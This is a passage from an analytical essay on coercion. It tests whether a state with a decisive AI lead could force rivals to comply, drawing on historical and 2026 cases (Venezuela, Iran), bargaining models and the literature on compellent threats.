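Japan's leaders gave way partly to gain time. Abe Masahiro, the shogun's chief councillor, took the unusual step of asking the regional lords for advice. Many wanted to refuse trade but avoid war until Japan could defend itself. The government began building gun batteries off Edo within weeks of Perry's first visit, and in 1855 it opened a naval school with Dutch instructors.

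As in China, another demand followed. In 1858 the American consul, Townsend Harris, obtained the trade agreement that Perry had given up seeking, partly by warning that British and French fleets would come to Japan after their war with China. The new treaty fixed Japan's tariffs and exempted Americans from Japanese courts. Anger over these concessions helped bring down the shogun's government in 1868.

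The government that replaced it built a modern army, navy and industry. It ended foreigners' legal privileges in 1899, defeated Russia in 1905 and recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911. In 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Perry had wanted coal and safe harbours, and his treaty did not restrict what Japan could build. A leading state that wanted its dominance to last would have to demand much more than he did, and a target would have more reason to refuse.

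### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. This is the closest precedent for a state having a decisive weapon that its rivals lack.

The US atomic arsenal was smaller than most people assumed. It held nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A crew of 39 needed about two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and still won. The committee estimated that the attack would not keep the Soviet army out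 of Western Europe or, in itself, make the Soviet Union surrender.

American leaders mostly hoped the atomic bomb would make Moscow more accommodating without an explicit threat. At a conference in London in September 1945, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and did not give way. By early 1948 communists had taken control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. That June, Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin.

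#### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into a permanent system of control. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented its plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines, and would inspect all countries for secret work. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only when the system was working.

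Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then discuss inspection. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

The two sides disagreed about the order because each wanted assurance that the other would comply before giving up its own position. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and would then have to trust Washington to carry out the last step. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would lose its advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Stalin had in fact ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945,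 so he may have been unwilling to accept any sequence. A leading state that asked rivals to open their AI laboratories first, and promised to share control of its own systems later, would be making an offer much like Baruch's.

#### Proposals for preventive war

If the Soviet Union would not agree to controls on atomic weapons, the United States could have attacked before its monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons. In the following years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control, under threat of war if necessary. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged the West to tell the Soviet Union, before it had the bomb, to leave Berlin and eastern Germany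 or see its cities destroyed.

Groves was describing brute force, since bombers could wreck a reactor without anyone's consent. Russell and Churchill wanted compellence and hoped the Soviet Union would yield without a war.

Truman's government chose neither, for military as well as moral reasons. It had few bombs and knew little about where the Soviet nuclear sites were. Its army had shrunk from eight million soldiers to well under one million, and the Soviet army could have answered an air attack by occupying France. Truman told officials in 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women and children. In a radio address in 1950 he called preventive war a weapon of dictators, "not of free democratic countries like the United States".

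The US government also expected its nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 to be the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, helped by designs that spies had taken from the American project.

#### Two readings of the monopoly

On one reading, the American nuclear monopoly achieved very little. Without a bomb of its own, the Soviet Union kept Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan and blockaded West Berlin, which American troops were defending. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that the American weapon made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak. The threat was also hard to believe, because Stalin knew that the United States would not destroy Moscow over the composition of Romania's government.

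On the other reading, the American nuclear monopoly kept Moscow from going further than it did. Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946, and later that year Moscow stopped pressing Turkey for bases on its straits. Stalin did not invade Yugoslavia after it defied him in 1948. During the Berlin blockade, his forces did not shoot down the American and British aircraft supplying the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. Holloway accepts part of this view too, and thinks the bomb probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force.

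The evidence that the American nuclear monopoly restrained Stalin is weak because each episode has another explanation. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no trace of it, and Iran had also promised Moscow an oil concession. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. This was the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but none of these planes could carry an atomic bomb, and the Berlin airlift was succeeding anyway. Early in 1950, only months after the first Soviet atomic test, Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, which fits the idea that the monopoly had held him back. But American troops had left South Korea in 1949, and communists had just won the civil war in China.

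The two readings are compatible if deterrence is easier than compellence. The monopoly may have kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe while failing to move it out of Eastern Europe. A state with a decisive edge would most want to stop its rival from catching up, and the monopoly did not achieve this.

### Venezuela, 2026

In late 2025 Trump pressed the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, to give up power. He had already put a large fleet in the Caribbean, and American forces were attacking boats they said were carrying drugs. In December he added a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers, but Maduro stayed in power. On 3 January 2026 American aircraft struck targets around Caracas, and special forces captured Maduro and flew him to New York for trial.

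The American capture of Nicolás Maduro followed a failed attempt at compellence. It was an act of brute force, since it required nothing from the Venezuelan government. It did not amount to conquest, because the Americans left within hours and Maduro's colleagues kept control of the army, the police and the ministries. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president.

Compellence then worked much better on her than on Maduro. Trump publicly warned that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate, and the fleet stayed offshore. Within days he announced that Venezuela would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil for sale under American control, and her government began releasing political prisoners. By the end of January she had signed a law opening the oil industry to private companies.

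Trump had asked Maduro to give up power. Maduro's successors could give up oil and prisoners and remain in office, and they had just seen what might happen to them personally if they refused. On 3 December Trump boasted that the United States had won the war in Venezuela "in one day", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. That is roughly true of the raid, but the concessions came over the following weeks, under a continuing threat, so they are poor evidence of how the Venezuelan government would behave if the threat ended.

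### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while the United States was still negotiating with Iran about its nuclear programme. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Trump gave shifting reasons for the war. According to Republic World's *Trump Says Iran Deal Creates ‘Wall To Nuclear Weapon’*, his wishes included an end to Iran's theocratic government, its ballistic missile programme and its support for militias such as Hezbollah in Lebanon.

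Iran chose Khamenei's son as its new leader and fought on. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil and natural gas. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, but talks failed and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports.

American demands had narrowed by late May. A draft deal described in the Associated Press's *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire* (2026) required Iran to clear its mines from the strait within 30 days and charge ships no tolls. In return, the United States would gradually lift its blockade and relax sanctions. The draft postponed talks on Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

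On 17 June Trump signed a 14-point memorandum with Iran, and Washington released the official text the same day (Treene, Liptak and Salem, 2026, *US releases official agreement with Iran. Read the 14-point text*). The memorandum called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and immediately allowed the country to sell oil freely (Associated Press, 2026, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*). But Republic World noted that Iran's government and missile programme were still in place, and that neither missiles nor militias seemed to be on the agenda for the next round of talks.

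The agreement lasted about three weeks. It ended in a dispute over control of the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Iran attacked commercial ships in early July, fighting resumed, and the US Navy restored its blockade on 14 July.

In early December the United States and Iran were each trying to compel the other. The American blockade had turned back 163 vessels, and Trump said it made a deal unnecessary, according to CBS News. Iran said it would keep the Strait of Hormuz closed until Washington met seven conditions. They included lifting the blockade and sanctions, withdrawing American forces from the surrounding region, and paying for war damage, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate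 its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran was willing to discuss the stockpile but would not send it abroad.

Neither blockade was complete. The US military said its blockade had stopped more than $30 billion of Iranian crude oil exports by 11 November, but Iran was still smuggling some oil out. Gulf exports had partly recovered and the White House said the strait was open, but attackers hit at least 19 ships in or near it between 1 and 27 November. Oil cost well over 30% more than before the war.

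Fearon's bargaining model helps to explain why air superiority did not decide the outcome. In the earlier example, a leading state with a 90% chance of winning and a war cost of 2 would accept no less than 88 out of 100. If the target can raise that cost to 30 by closing a trade route, the leading state should accept anything above 60, even though its chance of winning is the same. American weapons could destroy Iranian launchers far more easily than they could bring oil prices back down. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the war also became unpopular at home, and that Trump acknowledged it had probably contributed to his party's defeat in November's midterm elections.

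Iran also had little reason to trust an American promise, because the United States had attacked it during negotiations. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later, according to Hindustan Times. The United States could make the same complaint about Iran, which attacked ships in July.

### What AI did in the two campaigns

The clearest account of AI's role concerns Iran. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform from the data company Palantir, which had Anthropic's Claude model built in. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the system proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them by importance and assessed the results of strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude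 for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that it also recommended weapons, taking account of stockpiles and past performance, and used automated reasoning to evaluate whether a strike was legal. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that, according to a senior Pentagon official, the military had also used xAI's Grok model.

AI's main contribution was speed. One source told the Post that weeks of planning now happened almost in real time. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the aircraft, missiles and bombs they used worked without generative AI, and many of the satellites and other sensors that fed Maven were in service years earlier. On the first day of the Gulf War in 1991, the coalition flew more than 2,000 sorties with a plan written by people, though they had five months to prepare it.

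The pace of the strikes suggests that finding targets soon stopped being the main limit. According to O'Connor, the total had reached 13,000 after one month. If the first day saw 1,000, the average afterwards was only about 400 a day. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, a problem that a faster system could not have done much to solve. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards victory.

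AI's contribution to killing Khamenei is also unclear. O'Connor counts him among the targets struck with Maven's help, but The Decoder reports that Israeli missiles killed him, and Israel had its own intelligence on Iran's leaders.

Speed may have made mistakes worse. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often begin with a false assumption nobody questions, and that AI which merely copies existing procedures can repeat the errors faster.

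Much less evidence exists about AI in Venezuela. Semafor reported that Claude appeared, through Palantir's platform, on the screens of officials monitoring Maduro's capture, according to Semana's *Confirman que Estados Unidos usó inteligencia artificial para capturar a Nicolás Maduro*. Two people told Axios that the military had used Claude during the mission, but Axios could not establish what for. A federal appeals court ruling refers to a sensitive overseas operation, which press reports that Anthropic had put in the record linked to Venezuela, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The ruling does not itself confirm that the United States used AI to capture Maduro, contrary to Semana's headline. The raid depended on knowing where Maduro slept, suppressing air defences and landing trained soldiers, and nobody has shown publicly that AI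 was essential to any of these.

The court case arose because the government did not fully control the AI it was using. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and a few hours before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products within six months. The military kept using Claude in the meantime, and the Post's sources said the administration would use its legal powers to keep the technology if the company tried to withdraw it. In September the court ruled that the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A country's lead in AI may therefore belong to companies whose terms its government dislikes.

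Neither campaign tests what a decisive advantage in AI would do. American air power was already overwhelming against both countries before language models were added. In both campaigns, AI helped find and hit targets, which was already going well, but it did not make Maduro resign or get the Strait of Hormuz reopened.

### What the successes have in common

The table sets out the five episodes. In the Venezuelan row, the concessions are those that Rodríguez made after the raid.

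| Target | Edge | Demand | Threat or force | Concession | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1839–42 | Steamers and artillery | Money, trade, an island | War, then threat to Nanjing | All of these | Hong Kong for 155 years, but a second war within 14 |
| Japan, 1853–54 | Steam warships | Supplies, safety for sailors, trade | Display of force | Supplies and safety | Harsher treaty after 4 years, full tariff control regained by 1911 |
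| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Only nuclear arsenal | Freer Eastern Europe, nuclear controls | Mostly implied | None on either | Monopoly ended after 4 years |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Air power, intelligence, some AI | Maduro's exit, then oil and prisoners | Blockade, raid, threat of another | Oil, prisoner releases, a new oil law | Unsettled |
| Iran, 2026 | Air power, intelligence, AI targeting | Broad at first, then uranium and open strait | Bombing and blockade | Promise to dilute uranium | About 3 weeks |

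China, Japan and post-Maduro Venezuela all faced limited demands, so the Qing emperor, the shogun and Rodríguez could each comply and still govern. Maduro could not, and Iran's leaders had reason to think they couldn't either in February, when the attackers killed the head of state and talked of changing the government. By the time the United States asked for less, Iran had found that it could hurt the world economy by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

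In the successful cases, the target could also see the stronger side's superiority, on the Yangtze, in Edo Bay and over Caracas. But visibility alone was not enough, since Iran saw American superiority every day for weeks and did not give way for long. The American nuclear monopoly was also visible after Hiroshima, although the size of the arsenal was secret.

The targets that complied were also isolated. No outside power fought for China or Japan, and Venezuela's partners, Russia and China, did not send forces to defend it. By contrast, Iran had allied militias in Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen, and the Soviet Union needed no ally because its own army could threaten Western Europe. Compliance seems to depend on whether the target, or anyone willing to help it, can retaliate if the leading state presses its demand.

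These patterns are suggestive at best, because the cases are few and were not chosen at random. They are famous for a large advantage or a dramatic result. They leave out threats so convincing that the target complied quietly, and demands that a strong state considered but never made. Even in a random sample, three successes out of five would be consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Counting Maduro's refusal separately from his successor's compliance would make the count three out of six.

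## Why threats from stronger states fail, and what AI would change

When a militarily stronger state threatens a weaker one, it usually does not get everything it demands, at least in the cases scholars have recorded. Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change, such as giving up territory, and threatened force if it refused. Sechser left out threats between states already at war, vague demands, and land grabs where the challenger had already taken what it wanted. He kept apparent bluffs, because a target often cannot tell at the time whether a threat is serious. He counted a threat as a failure if the target refused and the challenger then got its way by force, as the American-led coalition did in Kuwait in 1991.

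Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41%.

| Type of challenger or threat | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger outspends the target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spends less than the target | 47 | 60% |
| Challenger has nuclear advantage | 33 | 18% |
| No nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger mobilises or displays forces | 162 | 50% |
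| No display of force | 48 | 12.5% |

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann apply a stricter test to the same data, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. By this standard, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. After they account for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that nuclear weapons add little to a compellent threat, partly because a nuclear weapon can destroy a city but cannot capture it intact. This applies less to AI, which could help an army take territory or rescue hostages. The figures for military spending are probably a better guide to the effect of an AI advantage.

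### The targets that never appear

The easiest targets may give way before anyone makes a threat. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, the weaker side concedes without being threatened in 60. The strong state makes threats in the other 40 and gets its way in 14. A dataset of threats would show a 35% success rate, although the strong state got its way in 74 of the 100 disputes.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states' threats failed because their demands were harder to meet. Territory or leadership was at issue in 51% of nuclear states' demands and 72% of other states' demands, so the nuclear states' demands were, if anything, easier to meet. Some targets also refused demands they could have met with little loss, as when North Korea would not release the captured American ship *Pueblo* in 1968. A statistical model that estimated both who receives threats and who complies gave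 much the same result. These checks make it less likely that harder demands explain the failures, but concessions that nobody recorded would be missing from any model.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, raise a related objection. A target that stays in a crisis has already considered the challenger's known strength and decided to risk a confrontation. The two sides that remain are therefore often well matched in commitment and capability, even if their armies are unequal, so military strength alone will not predict who gives way.

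So the statistics do not show that strength is useless. A state with a large AI lead might get many concessions the first time it asked. But to dominate every rival, it would also have to compel the ones that refused, and three explanations suggest why some would.

### Giving way invites the next demand

A target has reason to worry that giving way will show that threats work on it. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a challenger can overcome this worry by asking for less or offering something in return. But strong challengers tend to underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation, so they offer too little.

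Suppose a leading state demands an island worth 10 to the target, which would lose 30 by fighting. The leading state expects the target to comply. But if giving up the island raises the chance of a later demand, worth 40, from 20% to 80%, the target expects to lose another 24. It would lose 34 in total by complying, which is more than it would lose by fighting, so it fights. If the leading state had known this, it could have prevented the war by offering the target slightly more than 4.

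The Soviet Union's demands on its neighbours in 1939 show why a target might worry that giving in will lead to further demands. Stalin wanted land and bases from Finland to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Finland refused, fought for more than three months, and lost more territory than he had first demanded. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to Soviet bases in autumn 1939. The following summer the Soviet Union occupied and annexed all three, while Finland kept its independence. The war in Finland had killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, which gave Stalin a reason not to try again soon.

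Sechser (2018) argues in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* that states care less about their reputations, and give in to threats more readily, when they do not expect further challenges. He finds support for this in data on more than 200 threats. A growing AI lead would make further challenges seem likely, since the leading state could demand more every year.

However, a reputation for resisting is useful only if resistance hurts the challenger. If the leading state could defeat the target with almost no harm to itself, fighting would not discourage the next demand. Sechser's argument should therefore apply best to a leading state whose advantage is large but not yet decisive.

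### Asking for too much

Strong states also tend to make demands that a weak state would rather fight than accept. In *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015), the political scientist Phil Haun studied crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them, and it failed about half the time, most often because American demands threatened the survival of the target state or its government.

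Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, shows why a strong state might deliberately risk refusal by making large demands. A coercer rarely knows how much the target would concede to avoid a war. A larger demand gains more if the target accepts, but makes refusal more likely. A stronger coercer is more willing to take that risk.

Fearon's bargaining model gives a simple version. The prize is again worth 100, and the leading state has a 70% chance of winning a war. War would cost the target anything from 0 to 20, with every value equally likely, and only the target knows the true figure. It will accept any demand up to 70 plus its own cost. If a is the leading state's cost of war and B is the highest cost the target might face, the leading state does best to demand

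70 + (B − a)/2,

and the target refuses with probability ½(1 − a/B).

If war would cost the leading state 10, its best demand is 75, which the target will refuse 25% of the time. If AI reduces that cost to 2, the best demand rises to 79, and the target will refuse 45% of the time. The leading state's threats now fail almost twice as often, but its average gain rises from about 71 to 74, so a lower success rate can reflect a stronger position.

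By the same reasoning, threats should work more often against a target that seems determined, because the coercer demands less of it. A leading state could also choose to make modest demands. But if a war would do it little harm, it has less reason to care whether its threat succeeds. Haun thinks the United States has sometimes made demands it expected a target to reject, in order to justify a war. In such a case the threat fails, but the target may still lose everything, and its only protection is its ability to do the attacker serious harm.

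### Will compliance end the harm?

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that scholars and governments concentrate on making threats frightening and neglect assurance, Schelling's condition that the target must be spared if it complies. By his count, American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain an average of 13 times as many threats as assurances.

Pauly describes what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise not to attack if the target complies. Moving bombers close to a target shows that an attack is possible, but also suggests that it may come whatever the target does.

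Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even after complying. First, the coercer may use the same punishment to back several demands, so meeting one may not end it. In March 1997, for example, Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions on Iraq should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Second, another state may punish the target for its own reasons. Third, a concession may reveal something the coercer did not know about, such as a secret laboratory, and lead to a new demand.

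A coercer can respond to each problem. It can attach a separate punishment to each demand, show that it controls its allies and any domestic opponents of the deal, or reveal what it already knows, so that the target gives nothing away by confessing. Pauly does not think an assurance has to be perfect, because a target will accept a greater risk of a broken promise when the threatened punishment is more severe.

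AI could reduce a coercer's own losses from punishing a rival, which would give the rival less reason to believe that the punishment will end if it complies. Those losses are the usual reason to expect a coercer to stop once it has what it wants. Suppose continued cyberattacks would weaken a rival by an amount worth 5 to the leading state. If the attacks also bring the leading state losses of 20, it has every reason to stop when the rival complies. If the losses are only 2, it would gain by continuing.

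### Demands that disarm the target

All three problems are easier to overcome when the demand is small and does not affect the balance of power. A government that moves a border post or cuts a tariff keeps its army, industry and research, so it can still refuse if the leading state demands more. Closing an AI programme is different, because the target may need AI to resist the next demand.

Suppose a target state has assets worth 100 and expects to keep 30 if it fights today. If it gives up a border district worth 10, it keeps 90 and can fight almost as well as before. Closing its AI programme might also leave it with 90 at first. But if its army then falls so far behind that it would keep only 5 after a later war, the leading state could eventually take everything else. The target should refuse and fight unless it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that the leading state will keep its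 promise to demand nothing more.

Other governments remember what happened to Libya after it agreed to disarm. In December 2003, after talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been tricked into disarming. Gaddafi was years away from a working nuclear weapon in 2003, so keeping the programme might not have saved him. But other leaders under pressure to disarm may still fear that doing so would leave them open to attack.

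A state gives up less by admitting inspectors than by closing its facilities, but the inspectors learn where things are. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists, Iraq gave in to an American threat in 1997 and readmitted weapons inspectors, then refused a similar demand from Britain and the United States in 1998. They bombed Iraq for four days that December, and inspectors did not return until 2002. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Inspectors monitoring AI would visit data centres that the target's army may also use, so the target's government would also worry about spying.

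Rivals would find it even harder to accept handing over critical systems, as Clare imagines them doing. If the leading state controlled the software that runs a country's electricity grid or banks, it could enforce any later demand by switching them off, without invading.

A leading state might get further by making small demands one at a time. In *Bargaining over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997), Fearon studied concessions that make the next concession harder to refuse. A target may keep giving way if each concession shifts power only slightly, but a sudden large shift can make it fight. A leading state could first demand limits on chip purchases, then limits on the size of training runs, and finally closure. But this takes time, which is a problem for a state with a lead of only months.

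### Proving a secret advantage

The target also has to believe that the leading state can do what it threatens. In Sechser's data, threats with a display of force succeeded four times as often as threats without one. States may mobilise mainly when they are serious, so the display itself may not explain the whole difference. Still, a government can send warships to a rival's coast far more easily than it can display a flaw in the rival's software.

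Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), argue that secret cyber capabilities are poor tools of coercion. A way into an enemy's command network works only while the enemy is unaware of it, so revealing it to make a threat can make it useless. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, deter well partly because everyone knows roughly what they do. During the Cold War, James Hall, an American soldier spying for East Germany, passed on documents about Canopy Wing, an American project to disrupt Soviet military communications. Once Moscow knew about the project, it could start working on countermeasures.

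Secrecy also creates Fearon's problem of private information, because a target unaware of its weakness may push back hard in a crisis. Keeping the capability ready is also risky. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attack on nuclear command networks would probably need continuous access to them, and that the target might detect this access and retaliate.

How much a demonstration gives away depends on the capability.

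| Capability | Possible demonstration | What the target could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in large numbers | Public exercise, factory visits | Build jammers, netting and drones, over months or years |
| Missile defence | Test against the leading state's own missiles | Add decoys or more missiles |
| Access to a military network | Switch off a minor system | Find and close the way in, perhaps within days |
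| Submarine tracking | Show where boats were last week | Change routes, keep boats near home, look for the sensor |
| General hacking ability | Attack a test network in front of witnesses | Strengthen its networks without knowing which flaw to fix |
| Better military planning | War games against foreign officers | Study the moves, or dismiss the game as unrealistic |

Factories and drone fleets are the easiest capabilities to show, because their strength is in their numbers, and a target cannot eliminate them just by knowing how many there are. Submarine tracking is much harder to demonstrate. Showing a target a chart of its submarines' patrols from last week would prove that the leading state had found some of them, but not that it could find all of them at once. It would also warn a nuclear-armed target that its deterrent was in danger.

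AI could ease the problem for hacking by making each flaw easier to replace. A team that has spent two years finding one way into a network will not want to reveal it. If an AI system finds a new flaw every week and the target takes a month to repair each one, the leading state can reveal one and still have others. The target needs to believe that the system can find flaws, which the leading state could demonstrate on a neutral network. However, the target might use the warning to search its own networks with a model only a few months behind the leading state's.

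Advanced AI can also fabricate convincing satellite images, recordings and test results. A government might therefore distrust any digital evidence and insist on seeing a physical effect. This could push the leading state towards demonstrations that do real damage.

A leading state may have reason to keep its capability secret until the crisis has begun. Downes and Glaser expect a threat to work better when it surprises the target, because the target chose to enter the crisis without taking the weapon into account. Their example is the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945, when the United States could reveal the weapon by using it and Japan had no countermeasure ready. A state with an unknown AI-designed weapon might hope for the same effect.

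There is little evidence for this. Downes and Glaser find only ten explicit or tacit nuclear compellent threats since 1945, and count three as plausible successes. Japan's surrender is the only success they attribute to surprise alone, and historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to it. A leading state that keeps its strength secret also gives up whatever it could have won earlier by revealing it.

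### What might make AI-backed threats work better

Some threats would be more believable if they were easier and less risky to carry out. Few governments would believe a threat of war over a fishing dispute, but more might believe a leading state's threat to disable a port's computers for a day. AI might also let the leading state end the punishment within minutes of compliance, much as Schelling's policeman eases a painful hold, so the target would see that its own behaviour controlled the harm.

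But a threat that would take little sacrifice to carry out may suggest that the coercer does not care very much. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States struggles to coerce weak states partly because it has made force so easy to use. A target may reasonably think that a government willing to send drones will lose interest if drones are not enough. Her evidence comes from a small number of American threats. The argument applies best to a target that can survive the first round of punishment, and it matters less if the drones are enough.

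AI could also make compliance easier to check by comparing satellite images, electricity use and chip shipments to find hidden data centres. This would help the leading state catch cheating, but the monitoring must also be accurate enough to avoid false accusations. If a system has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant state each month, that state has a 46% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year. At 0.5% a month, the chance is about 6%. A government that expects to be punished for violations it has not committed has less reason to comply.

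Better surveillance would also make it easier to use Pauly's remedy of telling the target what the coercer already knows. A leading state could list the laboratories it has found and demand that the target close them, so the target would not fear revealing their locations by complying. But the list might reveal how the leading state found them and encourage the target to hide the next ones better.

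The leading state's promise is the hardest to verify. That state could let inspectors from the target examine its military AI, or place money and equipment with a third country that would give them to the target if the leading state broke the deal. Both sides might agree on an AI inspector that reads secret files but reports only whether a site breaks the rules. These arrangements could expose cheating, but someone must still be able to punish it. If the leading state can defeat the target and the third country together, it can take back the money and expel the inspectors. Its promise is therefore more believable if the target can still retaliate, but a state seeking complete dominance would want to remove that ability.

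### Drexler's coercion for mutual benefit

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that a state should use pressure to push its rival towards an arrangement that makes both safer. Advanced AI would design and build defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with inspection systems that confirm what each side has while protecting its legitimate secrets. Both states would keep their independence. Drexler thinks governments overlook this possibility because they assume defence cannot win, their military institutions are built around beating an enemy, and they fear the other side will cheat.

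Much of the pressure would come from the arms race. Drexler borrows Schelling's distinction between a threat, which commits a state to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, which describes what would happen anyway. One state would warn the other that continuing to race could destroy them both, and use open analysis to show that a defensive alternative was possible. Drexler recommends moving in small steps and avoiding visible confrontation, and he would welcome the same pressure from the other side.

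He illustrates the choice with hypothetical payoffs. If both states cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each faces a gamble between gaining and losing about 100. Each state would therefore gain 5 by secretly cheating on a cooperative rival. But if discovery leads to a race with even odds, which is worth zero on average, a 5% chance of discovery would cancel that gain. For evenly matched states, these payoffs support Drexler's emphasis on verification.

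Drexler's payoffs give a state with a decisive edge much less reason to cooperate. If it has a 99% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 98 to it, compared with 95 for cooperating. Under these payoffs, any state more than 97.5% sure of winning should refuse to cooperate. Drexler acknowledges that his numbers reflect material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory.

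The technical premise is also unproven. Drexler offers as a truism that "advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", but a defender may not have enough resources to position them everywhere, and a small failure against nuclear weapons could destroy a city. His open analysis might not convince a rival either, since the rival could suspect the leading state's AI of reaching conclusions that suit that state. The rival would need models good enough to check the analysis independently.

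A rival might also see little difference between Drexler's warning and an ordinary threat. He argues that if a rival understood that mutual security was possible and still refused it, the refusal would signal hostile intent, and a military build-up would be a natural response. But a rival might refuse because it feared inspections would expose its missile launchers or doubted the defences would work. If the leading state treated that refusal as hostile and armed faster, the rival would have more reason to think the offer had been an ultimatum.

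## What rivals can do before and after a decisive edge

The last step of the argument is that rivals cannot recover once the leading state dominates them. But a rival that sees a decisive edge coming has reason to act sooner, while it can still sabotage or attack the leading state's AI projects, or bargain over them.

### Why a rival might fight early

Fearon argued that preventive war occurs because states cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large, fast shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

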